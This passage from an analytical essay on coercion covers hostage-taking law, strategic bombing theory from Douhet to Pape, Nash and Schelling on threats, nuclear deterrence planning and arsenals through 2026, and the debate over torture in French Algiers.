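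The ruling could be criticised as too lenient or too harsh. The charter of the earlier Nuremberg tribunal had listed the killing of hostages as a war crime, without exceptions. The defence claimed that the Allies had done the same things, and the Nuremberg Trials Project records its argument that the French general Leclerc had threatened to shoot five Germans for one French soldier. The judges thought a treaty on the subject was badly needed, and they held the generals somewhat less to blame because governments had failed to write one after the First World War.

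### What the law forbids now

Governments adopted the Fourth Geneva Convention in August 1949. Under Article 33, no protected person may be punished for an offence he or she did not personally commit. The article also bans collective penalties, intimidation, terrorism, pillage, and reprisals against protected people and their property. Article 34 bans taking hostages, so an army can no longer justify the practice by giving a warning or holding a hearing.

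Protected people under the Fourth Geneva Convention are, broadly, civilians in the hands of a hostile state of which they are not citizens. A separate article of the convention bans hostage-taking in civil wars. The first Additional Protocol of 1977, which the United States has not ratified, extended the ban on reprisals to attacks on enemy civilians outside the attacker's control. A United Nations convention of 1979 defines hostage-taking as detaining someone and threatening to kill, injure or keep detaining them to make a third party do something. It obliges states to prosecute hostage-takers or extradite them. The statute of the International Criminal Court lists hostage-taking as a war crime but has no separate crime of collective punishment.

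On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 to Gaza. Two days later a Hamas spokesman threatened to kill a civilian captive each time Israel bombed homes in Gaza without warning. Israel went on bombing, but Hamas did not announce any such executions. Hamas could get more in exchange for living captives than for dead ones. During a week's truce that November, Hamas and its allies released 105 hostages, and Israel freed 240 Palestinian prisoners. They exchanged them in daily batches, and Israel offered another day of truce for every ten more hostages released, so neither side had to trust the other for long.

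Hamas also used the threat to deter rescues. After Israeli troops freed four hostages in June 2024, Hamas gave guards new instructions for when soldiers approached. At the end of August, guards shot six hostages in a tunnel in Rafah as troops operated nearby. In October 2025, Hamas released the last twenty living hostages in exchange for nearly 2,000 prisoners and detainees.

In November 2023, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, described both the holding of hostages and Israel's collective punishment of Palestinian civilians as war crimes. Israel denied punishing civilians collectively and said its war was against Hamas.

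Hamas had reason to expect that Israel would trade prisoners for captives. In 2011 Israel had freed 1,027 prisoners in exchange for one soldier, Gilad Shalit. One of the freed prisoners was Yahya Sinwar, who later led Hamas in Gaza and helped plan the 2023 attack.

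## Bombing of civilians and the theory of coercion, from 1921

An army usually had to beat the enemy's soldiers before it could reach the towns behind them. Aircraft could fly over the soldiers, and in the 1920s a few officers concluded that bombers would win the next war quickly by terrifying civilians.

The boldest of them was Giulio Douhet, an Italian general who had spent a year in prison during the First World War for criticising his superiors. In *The Command of the Air*, Douhet (1921) asked readers to imagine about 20 tons of explosive, incendiary and gas bombs falling on a city centre within a few minutes. Fires would spread, and the gas would keep rescuers away. An air force could do the same to 50 cities in a day or two, and people in places not yet hit would flee to the countryside. They would soon "rise up and demand an end to the war", perhaps before their army had even mobilised.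 He thought anti-aircraft guns were a waste of money, and that a country could protect itself only by bombing the enemy harder.

Douhet had little evidence for this. His example was a panic in the Italian city of Brescia, which began when a mourner at a funeral for air-raid victims mistook a bird for an enemy plane. Bombing clearly frightened people, but for his plan to work, they also had to turn on their government, and the government had to give in.

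### Britain, Germany and Japan

German bombers killed more than 40,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941. At first the raids set some Londoners against their leaders. The politician Harold Nicolson wrote in his diary that people in the working-class East End were bitter and had reportedly booed the king and queen. A colleague told him there might have been a revolution if the Germans had bombed only the east. Then bombs fell on the wealthy West End and on Buckingham Palace, and the queen said she was glad because she could now face the East End. Nicolson was recording gossip, so his diary is weak evidence that a revolution was possible, but the government did not ask for peace.

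Baliga and Sjöström (2023), in *Optimal Compellence*, use these events to motivate a model of when inflicting pain turns citizens against their leader. The attacker may be a "hawk", who would exploit a country that gave in, or a "dove", who would leave it in peace. The country's leader knows which type he faces, but its citizens don't. They also suspect he has selfish reasons for holding out, and they will revolt only if they think those reasons are strong enough. Hurting the leader gives him more reason to yield. But if he still refuses, citizens are more inclined to believe that he is protecting them, so they rally round him.

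An attacker who wants a revolt should therefore hurt the population as much as possible and mostly spare the leader, but one who wants the leader himself to yield should hurt only him. By this reasoning, a more rational German air force would have left the palace alone and dropped more bombs on the East End. Even that would fail if the bombing convinced people that the attacker was a hawk, and by 1940 the British had plenty of other reasons to think Germany was one.

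British and American bombers later killed several hundred thousand German civilians. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey questioned thousands of survivors. It found that bombing had depressed people and weakened their belief in victory, but that people in the worst-hit towns were not much more demoralised than those in moderately damaged ones. Most people kept going to work, and in a police state they could do little about their despair.

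Surrender also offered Germans less relief than Douhet had assumed. The Allies had demanded unconditional surrender since 1943, and Baliga and Sjöström point out that Germans expected the Russians to take revenge for what German troops had done to them. Surrendering would stop the bombing, but q, the chance of suffering after compliance, was still high.

Douhet's defenders can argue that nobody tried his plan properly. Air forces in Europe never dropped gas on cities, and they spent years on what he had expected to take days. In their introduction to Douhet, the historians Joseph Harahan and Richard Kohn respond that he was partly to blame, since he greatly overestimated the damage a ton of bombs would do and underestimated the defences.

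Japan is the best case for the theory that bombing civilians can force a government to surrender. An American fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people, but Japan did not surrender. On 6 August an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Three days later the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria and a second bomb hit Nagasaki, and within a week Japan had accepted the Allies' terms. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, calls the two bombs the great exception to the failure of terror bombing, and argues that their real target was the survivors in Tokyo. But the Soviet attack also ended Japan's hope that Moscow would help it negotiate a better peace. The atomic bombings and the Soviet attack came so close together that historians still disagree about which mattered more.

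### What a threat is worth

After the war, the mathematician John Nash worked out how much someone can gain from a threat without carrying it out. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) was a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In it, Nash reached a solution in two ways, first from general properties that a solution ought to have and then from a model of how the two parties negotiate. Nash (1953) published a fuller version under the same title.

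In the model, each party first commits to a specific threat that it must carry out if the talks fail, and then makes a demand. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. If not, both carry out their threats. When the parties are bargaining over money, or anything else they can pass freely between them, Nash's solution gives each what it would get if the talks failed, plus half of their combined gain from agreeing.

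Suppose two parties have 10 to divide and get nothing unless they agree. Each then receives 5. Suppose instead that the first party can threaten to inflict a harm of 5 (H) on the second while losing 1 (K) itself. If the talks fail, the first party ends up with −1 and the second with −5. Agreement improves their combined position from −6 to 10, a gain of 16, and each receives half of that gain. The first party ends up with −1 + 8 = 7 and the second with −5 + 8 = 3. The threat therefore shifts 2 units from the second party to the first, which equals (H − K)/2.

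| Threat | If the talks fail | Gain from agreeing | Final split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 10 | 5 and 5 |
| First party: H = 5, K = 1 | −1 and −5 | 16 | 7 and 3 |
| First party: H = 12, K = 6 | −6 and −12 | 28 | 8 and 2 |
| Both parties: H = 5, K = 1 | −6 and −6 | 22 | 5 and 5 |

How much a threat wins depends on the difference between H and K. The threat in the third row does only 2 units of harm for each unit the threatening party loses, compared with 5 in the second row, but it wins more. If a party can make any of its threats larger in proportion, or can bear only a certain loss, it should choose the threat that does the most harm per unit of its own loss and make it as large as it can. A rational bargainer who doesn't care about the other side's pain will therefore look for ways to cause a great deal of it at little loss to itself.

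Yet nobody gets hurt, because both parties know all the figures and, whatever the threats, some division of the 10 leaves both better off than a breakdown. In the last row, the threats don't change the split, but neither party can safely give up its threat because its share would then fall to 3.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach the same figures by splitting the problem into two games. In one, the parties cooperate to maximize their total and share it equally, which gives each 5. In the other, they compete to show who could do better in a fight, and the first party wins 2 from the second. They show that when money can change hands freely, several rival solutions give the same answer as Nash's. They suggest that an arbitrator could use this solution to settle disputes fairly, but don't claim that it describes how people actually bargain. Calling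 it fair is odd, because the arbitrator would award 7 to the party with the crueller threat.

Nash's model assumes that the parties have already bound themselves to their threats, so it leaves out the problem of whether to carry out a threat after a refusal. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

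The result that nobody gets hurt also depends on the parties being free to adjust their demands. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined a culture in which anyone who says "cross my heart" is absolutely bound by his offer. If each side knows the least the other would accept, the first to make such an offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But if they bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives. They are then stuck with incompatible demands, although neither was irrational or mistaken about what the other would accept. Private information about resolve can also cause bargaining to break down.

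Schelling also noticed a defence against extortion. If two countries are bargaining over tariffs on cheese and cars, one may threaten to raise a different tariff purely to hurt the other. The threat can't affect the talks if the threatened country's negotiators have authority to discuss only cheese and cars.

### The power to hurt

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguished hurting people from defeating them. Two armies can cancel each other out, but one country's suffering does nothing to reduce the other's. Causing pain also gains nothing directly, so its main use is to influence what someone does next.

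The power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because people can't avoid harm they have already suffered. Past harm can move them only by making them expect more. Schelling's example is Denmark, which came through the Second World War almost undamaged because it submitted to the threat of German violence. In 1847 an American army took Mexico City with little brutality and got everything it wanted from Mexico. The Mexicans already knew what the Americans could do, because a few months earlier General Winfield Scott had bombarded Veracruz and refused to let women and children leave.

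Douhet's basic rule, by contrast, was to do the greatest damage in the shortest possible time. That makes sense for destroying an enemy's aircraft on the ground, but when the aim is coercion, it gives people little time to yield and leaves them with less to save by yielding.

Schelling also argued that coercion works only if the two sides' interests are not completely opposed. If the coercer enjoys the victim's pain more than anything the victim could do for him, the two cannot bargain. Nash's model depends on the same condition, because if one party always gained exactly what the other lost, an agreement would produce no gain for them to share.

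Between the wars, Britain bombed Arabian tribes to make them obey, and the method met Schelling's conditions for coercion better than the Blitz did. Lord Portal, a senior air force officer, said that a tribe must be told as clearly as possible how it could avoid being bombed, though he was defending his own service's methods and may have flattered them. The people of a small tribe could largely decide for themselves whether to comply, whereas Londoners couldn't decide to end the war. Schelling observed that the bombs terrified Londoners, but that Churchill saw them as a cause of inefficiency because they made people late for work.

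### Why compellence is thought harder

Schelling coined the word "compellence" because he thought making someone act was a different problem from deterring him. One difference is that a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, since the target only has to refrain from acting, while a compellent threat needs a deadline, or the target can keep putting off compliance. Biddle explains that the target cannot comply if the deadline comes too soon and does not need to if it is too distant.

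Assurance is also easier in deterrence than in compellence. If the target stays where it is, it is not under attack and has some reason to believe it will not be. A compellent demand often leaves the target unsure how much more it will have to concede. During the Cold War, Western soldiers in West Berlin were obviously there to deter an attack on the city. Schelling argued that if they had marched into East Berlin, the Soviet side could not have known how far to retreat.

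Compliance with a compellent threat is also visible. A government that withdraws its army after an ultimatum has publicly submitted, whereas one that doesn't invade its neighbour can say it never meant to. This adds to C, the cost of complying, because other states may expect the government to give way again. The political scientist Alexander Downes, whom Biddle quotes, thinks strong states tend to underestimate this effect and so offer too little in return.

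These reasons are plausible, but researchers can't use success rates to confirm that compellence is harder than deterrence. When a state doesn't attack, nobody can be sure whether a threat deterred it or it never planned to, so there is no reliable count of deterrence successes for comparison.

The political scientist Todd Sechser listed 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001, cases in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened to use force. The targets met all the demands in fewer than half of these cases. The rate falls further if one leaves out targets that gave in only after the challenger had used serious force. The exclusion matters because a state that yields after losing a battle may be responding to the defeat rather than the threat.

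Sechser made his list because he thought earlier researchers had counted the wrong things. They had often used general lists of military disputes and treated a threat as successful if the target didn't respond with force. On this basis, democracies seemed to make more effective threats than dictatorships. In 2012 Downes and Sechser argued that many of these disputes contained no threat, and that a target can ignore a demand without using force. When they repeated the comparison with Sechser's cases, they found no good evidence that democracies made more effective threats.

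### Punishing civilians or defeating the army's plan

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examined 33 air campaigns and distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians, from denial, which convinces a government that its military plan will fail. He concluded that punishment with conventional bombs rarely works, but denial can. According to Biddle, he found that leaders who care enough about what is at stake will often let their people suffer for it, and that the secret police can frighten civilians more effectively than distant bombers. He also doubted the effectiveness of raising the damage gradually and of attacking the enemy's leaders and communications.

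Pape's main evidence comes from comparing campaigns. American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 failed, he argued, because the guerrillas the North supported in the South needed few supplies. By 1972 the North was fighting with tanks and large units, which needed fuel and ammunition that bombers could destroy, and it agreed to terms. But the terms had also improved for the North, since the United States no longer insisted that Northern troops leave the South, so C had fallen as well.

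The weak point of any such list is deciding what caused each surrender. Pape attributed Japan's surrender to the blockade and the Soviet attack, which made Japan's plan to defend the home islands hopeless. Someone who gave more weight to Hiroshima would count the same surrender as a success for punishment.

In 2001, Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested the argument statistically on attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. Attackers were more likely to succeed when the target's forces were vulnerable to bombing, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no clear difference. Attackers did worse when they demanded a change of leadership. Whether the target was a democracy made no difference either, which doesn't fit well with Baliga and Sjöström's prediction that hurting the population is more likely to be the best policy against democracies.

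In *Denial vs. Punishment*, Nakao (2017) describes most present-day scholars as sceptical of bombing civilians to coerce a government, but names Karl Mueller, John Warden and Barry Watts among those who partly disagree. His own model may explain why the evidence is hard to interpret. Two sides start a war with equal forces, and in each round a side can attack the other's forces, punish it by inflicting greater pain without weakening those forces, or surrender. Both sides attack forces while they are evenly matched, but once one is nearly beaten, the other turns to punishment to make it surrender sooner.

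If real wars follow this pattern, punishment will often come just before surrender, after earlier fighting has decided who will win. Observers may therefore give it too much credit. Punishment could still save or kill many people by changing how long the war lasts. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare sides that were losing equally badly, some with bombed cities and some without.

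Denial has a similar problem. A government whose army is collapsing may surrender because the enemy is about to take what it wants by brute force. Biddle complains that Pape paid too little attention to armies on the ground. During NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, for instance, a vague threat of invasion may have helped persuade Slobodan Milošević to give up Kosovo.

In July 2022, while Russian missiles were hitting Ukrainian cities, Janina Dill, Marnie Howlett and Carl Müller-Crepon asked more than a thousand Ukrainians to choose between ways of conducting the war that differed in how many people would die, how much territory Ukraine would keep and how independent it would be. People strongly preferred to keep their territory and independence, even when concessions would have saved many lives or lowered the risk of a nuclear strike. If these answers were sincere, C was very high, partly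 because Russian rule would itself bring suffering. But the choices were hypothetical, and the survey took place five months into the war.

In October 2022 Russia began a sustained campaign against Ukraine's power stations. Polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that the share of Ukrainians who opposed giving up any territory fell from 87 per cent in September 2022 to about half by the end of 2024. Ukraine also lost many soldiers in that time, and its foreign aid became less certain, so the polls can't show how much of the change the bombing caused.

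## Nuclear deterrence as a standing threat to civilians, 1945 to 2026

Allied bombers took years to wreck Germany's cities and had to fight the German air force to reach them. By the late 1950s the United States could kill tens of millions of Soviet civilians in a day without first beating the Soviet army, and the Soviet Union was acquiring the same power over Americans. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have kept nuclear weapons ready ever since, mainly for deterrence. The civilians under threat are much like hostages, since they can do little to influence the decision that would kill them.

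### The American war plan of 1961

In the spring of 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, who had lectured on blackmail two years earlier, was advising the Pentagon on its nuclear war plans. He drafted a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asking how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if they carried out their plans. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalls that he expected them to have no answer, but they promptly sent a graph showing 275 million deaths within hours, rising to 325 million after six months.

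In a second answer, the Joint Chiefs expected about 100 million more deaths in eastern Europe and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries nearby, such as Finland and India. Fallout might kill another 100 million among America's allies in western Europe, depending on the wind. The two answers together came to about 600 million deaths, roughly a fifth of the people then alive, not counting anyone killed by Soviet retaliation. The planners also left out deaths from fire because they found its effects hard to predict. Ellsberg thinks a realistic figure would have been a billion or more.

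Historians have had trouble finding the documents Ellsberg saw. Burr (2023) describes another estimate based on the war plan, for a conflict over West Berlin. It predicted that a full attack would kill 212 million people, including 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million. The version of Burr's text at the National Security Archive compares this with Ellsberg's first figure of 275 million, which is the fairest comparison. The Berlin estimate is about a quarter lower, but by either estimate the plan would have killed several times as many people as the Second World War.

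The plan used the same target list however the war began. The Joint Chiefs thought the war would most likely begin with an American first strike during a losing or escalating conventional war, and least likely with retaliation for a Soviet surprise attack. The list included 151 urban targets, and American forces would have bombed China's large cities even if China had taken no part in the war. China was therefore about as likely to be bombed if it stayed out (q) as if it fought (p), and if its leaders had known this, they would have had little reason to stay out. The planners also kept no weapons in reserve. After the attack, the United States would have had little left to threaten and so no way to bargain for an end to the war.

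### Assured destruction and the submarines

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted to know how many weapons were enough. He settled on a standard that he called "assured destruction". Even after a surprise attack, the United States should be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. (In 1965 he had asked for somewhat more.)

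McNamara's analysts estimated that the equivalent of 400 one-megaton bombs would kill 74 million people and destroy 76 per cent of industry. Doubling the number would kill another 22 million people but destroy only one more percentage point of industry. The standard was based more on these diminishing returns than on any evidence about what would deter Soviet leaders, and McNamara found it useful for refusing the air force's requests for more missiles.

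A threat to retaliate needs weapons that will survive the first attack, and submarines are the hardest to find. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) report that Britain always keeps at least one of its four missile submarines at sea, with about 40 warheads on board. Because the replacement submarines are late, patrols that lasted 60 or 70 days in the 1970s now last 150 to 200. Submarines can also make an enemy more nervous, because missiles launched from close to its coast arrive much sooner than missiles launched from another continent.

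Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each nuclear-armed submarine, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The options are said to include retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's navy and leaving the decision to the commander. Officials destroy these "letters of last resort" unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

A prime minister who thinks retaliation is pointless can order the commander to hold fire without weakening deterrence, but only if the order stays secret. In 2015 Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition, said publicly he would never use nuclear weapons. When an MP asked Theresa May in 2016 whether she would authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people, she said yes, and added that Britain's enemies needed to know it.

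### Who would retaliate, and why

If a surprise attack had already killed most people in Britain, retaliation would kill millions of other people and save nobody. After a smaller attack, retaliation could make things worse, because the enemy might then destroy the cities it had spared. The besieging commander had the same problem when a town refused to surrender, but he could hope that punishing it would frighten the next one.

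Threats on behalf of allies are even harder to believe. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether they would defend France. The United States was nevertheless threatening to start a nuclear war if the Soviet army overran West Berlin.

One answer is to delegate the decision to retaliate. From 1958 President Eisenhower secretly allowed senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if he was incapacitated or they lost contact with Washington. Ellsberg found that the commander in the Pacific had passed this authority to his subordinates. Communication links from Washington to Hawaii and from Hawaii to the western Pacific each failed about once a day. President Kennedy kept the policy when he learned of it, according to UMass Amherst. The policy made retaliation more likely if Washington was destroyed, but it also made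 accidental war more likely, and it couldn't make the threat more believable because it was secret.

A state can also claim that its missiles will launch without anyone deciding to fire them. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically, and his colleagues at the table repeated the word "automatically". In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass the power to launch to officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed.

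Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, uses an example to show how a state can gain by limiting its own options. Two states each decide whether to escalate. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1, but if both do, each loses 5. In one equilibrium, each escalates with a probability of one in five, so there is a 4 per cent chance that both do, and each loses 0.2 on average. If one state first makes it visibly impossible for itself to back down, the other gives way and the first is certain to gain 1. If both do this at once, each loses 5. Slantchev also warns that an alarm sensitive enough to catch every attack will sometimes respond to something harmless, and a fully automatic system would then start the war.

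### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's own answer was that a state can do something that makes nuclear war a little more likely, such as putting bombers on alert or sending warships to stop an enemy's, and leave the other side to decide whether to let the danger continue. It needn't threaten to start a war on purpose. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A climber roped to another near a cliff can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can frighten his companion by moving to where he might slip. This use of shared risk is known as brinkmanship.

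Suppose two states dispute a city. Each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The defender would lose 10 by giving up the city, and the challenger would lose 5 by giving up its claim. Neither would choose war to avoid these smaller losses, but both might stay in a crisis in which the chance of accidental war is 1 per cent on the first day and doubles every day after that. Each morning the challenger can withdraw or hold on for one more day in the hope that the defender will give way that evening.

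| Day | Chance of war that day | How likely the defender must be to give way for the challenger to hold on | Chance of war by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 39% | 3% |
| 3 | 4% | 79% | 7% |
| 4 | 8% | withdraws in any case | – |

On the third day, the challenger's expected loss from the risk of war is 4, and it may still have to withdraw the next morning and lose 5. It holds on only if it thinks the defender is very likely to give way. On the fourth day, its expected loss from the risk of war alone would be 8, so it withdraws. The defender wins because it has more at stake, although war would hurt both equally.

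If each state had known the other's losses, the challenger would have withdrawn on the first morning, without risk to either. Instead, they ran a 7 per cent risk of war. This gave each an expected loss of about 7, more than the challenger would have lost by withdrawing at once.

Real crises also carry risks that no leader has chosen. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Navy dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, dissuaded him.

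### Kavka's and Gauthier's paradoxes

In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which, contrary to what most people think, it seems permissible to intend a wrong act. A state can probably prevent a terrible attack, but only if it sincerely intends to retaliate against innocent people. Retaliating would be wrong because it would kill them for nothing. Intentions usually matter because they lead to acts, but this one would probably prevent both the attack and the retaliation.

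Kavka also argued that a good and rational leader can't sincerely intend to retaliate, because he knows that he would have no reason to do it. He might have to make himself a worse person or hand the decision to someone worse. In 1983 Kavka gave a simpler version of the problem. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make him ill for a day. He doesn't have to drink it to get the money. But he knows that by the afternoon he will already have won or lost the money and will have no reason to drink the toxin, so it is hard to see how he could intend to.

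The Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez rejected Kavka's first conclusion in 1987. They argued that a government must not intend to kill innocent people, even conditionally, and must give up the threat whatever the consequences. Bluffing doesn't solve the problem, because thousands of officers have to be ready to obey the order. The theologian Paul Ramsey had earlier compared deterrence to preventing car accidents by tying babies to the bumpers. People in a targeted city, unlike the babies, can live ordinary lives, but the comparison explains why some people object to the threat even if it works.

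David Gauthier, another philosopher, argued in 1984 that carrying out the threat could be rational. Suppose a country faces a 50 per cent chance of an attack that would do it 100 units of harm. If it intends to retaliate, the chance falls to 5 per cent, but retaliating would add another 20 units of harm. The intention therefore lowers its expected harm from 50 units to 6. Gauthier thought that if the attack came anyway, the country should still retaliate, because it had been right to accept that risk.

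The strongest reply is that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. Derek Parfit imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad so that a robber can't threaten him. Taking the drug is rational even though his actions under its influence aren't. Similarly, the intention to retaliate may have been worth forming, but after an attack deterrence has already failed, and retaliating can't change that. In 1994 Gauthier largely gave up his earlier view and came to think that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so left her better off than if she had never adopted it. Keeping a promise often passes this test, but carrying out a failed threat doesn't, except perhaps as part of a longer policy. A conqueror with many more towns to take may have such a policy, but a country that has just lost its cities probably doesn't.

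David Lewis doubted that real governments need to intend to retaliate in order to deter an attack. An enemy facing thousands of surviving warheads can't be sure what angry or frightened people will do with them. If Lewis was right, Kavka's puzzle is sound but seldom arises, because a leader can deter an attack while privately planning not to retaliate.

### Whether the threat kept the peace

The great powers have not fought an all-out war with each other since 1945, though American and Chinese troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Fear of nuclear war is an obvious explanation. Schelling thought it kept the West from intervening when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956. But the political scientist John Mueller argued that memories of two world wars, and the victors' satisfaction with what they had won, would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons. This peace may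 also be less unusual than it looks. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset compared it with the record of wars since 1823 and found that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to stand out clearly from the earlier pattern.

Nuclear weapons have not prevented every attack on the states that own them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In May 2025 India bombed Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles. Kristensen and Korda report that both sides took deliberate steps to keep that conflict conventional. Fear of nuclear war may therefore have limited the fighting without preventing it.

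False alarms are evidence on the other side. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The incident can count as a success for human judgement or as a narrow escape.

Eighty years without nuclear war is weak evidence about the risk. If the chance of war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding it for 80 years would have been 45 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would still have been 9 per cent. And a policy that usually keeps the peace may still cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the great powers would have fought another war like the Second World War, killing 60 million people. A 10 per cent chance of the war in Ellsberg's table, with 600 million dead, is equally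 bad if judged only by expected deaths. Nobody knows whether the true chance was above or below 10 per cent.

### Cities, forces and what states declare

McNamara proposed a different war plan in a 1962 speech. The United States would attack the enemy's military forces and spare its cities, giving the enemy a reason to spare American cities in return. In the report's terms, this would have lowered q. But an attack on missiles works best before the enemy has launched them, so a plan to hit forces can look like a plan to strike first. Many bases are also near cities, and fallout would kill people far from either.

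Modern missiles make this worse because one missile can carry enough warheads to attack up to ten silos. A government that expects to lose its missiles may fire them on the first warning, even a false one. Aiming only at cities leaves the enemy's weapons safe and its leaders calmer, but it means planning to massacre civilians. Whether aiming at cities or at weapons would kill fewer people depends on how much the fear of losing missiles raises the chance of war.

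In 2013 the United States said it would not intentionally target civilians. France threatens unacceptable damage to an enemy's political, economic and military centres, most of which are in cities. When Britain and France ratified the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, both declared that its new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons. In their view, therefore, the Protocol's ban on reprisals against enemy civilians does not cover nuclear reprisals.

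China says it will never use nuclear weapons first and repeated this in November 2025. It has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, but the US Defense Department believes China is preparing to launch on warning. Russia widened its conditions for nuclear use in November 2024 and now treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they would both respond to any extreme threat to Europe.

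### Forces and treaties in late 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were available for use, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Usable warheads | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
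| India | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The Chinese and Indian deployments are uncertain. The total number of warheads is still falling as Russia and the United States dismantle old ones, but the number of usable warheads is rising. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in March President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and said France would stop publishing the arsenal's size.

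New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), a critical editorial, says President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the limits while they negotiated. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

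On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they set out no steps towards limits. Kommersant's *Три в уме* explains that Russia also wants any wider agreement to cover British and French weapons. Britain and France refuse because their arsenals are much smaller.

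The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to give notice of missile tests. Russia already has such agreements with the other two. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but that it would be hard for him to make deep cuts.

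## Whether torture serves to gain information or to intimidate, since 1957

A torturer starts by hurting his prisoner and offers to stop in return for an answer, whereas governments with nuclear missiles hope never to fire them. The best-known claim that torture works comes from Algiers, where the National Liberation Front (FLN), which was fighting to end French rule in Algeria, began bombing cafés and other public places in 1956. According to Riegler (2008), the FLN hoped that French reprisals would win it popular support. In January 1957 the French government sent in General Jacques Massu and 6,000 paratroopers. They tortured prisoners on a large scale, and by the autumn they had destroyed the bombing network.

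According to the New Statesman (2014), historians usually conclude that information from torture broke the FLN's fighters, but that French brutality alienated the Algerian people. Algeria became independent in 1962.

### What broke the bombing network

The political scientist Darius Rejali disputes the first half of that verdict in Salon's *Does torture work?* (2004). He thinks the French won through informers and overwhelming force. Massu's men took a census of the casbah, the old quarter of about 80,000 people. They gave everyone an identity card, painted a number on each block and appointed a warden to report on it. Every morning hooded informers stood at the exits and picked out suspects. The FLN exposed its sympathisers to the army by calling a general strike. Massu arrested between 30 and 40 per cent of the casbah's men and boys.

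Prisoners talked under torture, but much of what they told the French was useless. They named dead men, or hiding places that their comrades had already left. The FLN had told its fighters that if they had to name someone, they should name members of a more moderate nationalist movement, so the French helped the FLN destroy its rival. Soldiers tortured one locksmith for three days while he had the address of a bomb factory in his pocket, written in Arabic, which they couldn't read. The factory was empty by the time they raided it.

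Rejali knows of only one case in Algiers where torture revealed something important. In September 1957 a messenger told the army where the last FLN leader in the city was hiding, which informers had reported months before. He also revealed that the French government was secretly negotiating with the FLN, which the army had not known.

It is hard to separate informers from torture as neatly as Rejali does. Some informers were captured FLN members who had changed sides, and fear of torture may well have helped persuade them. His figures on scale are stronger evidence against the official story. The head of the city's police, Paul Teitgen, signed orders to detain 24,000 people, and Rejali reports that soldiers routinely tortured 80 per cent of the men and 66 per cent of the women. That comes to more than 15,000 people, far more than can have known where a bomb was.

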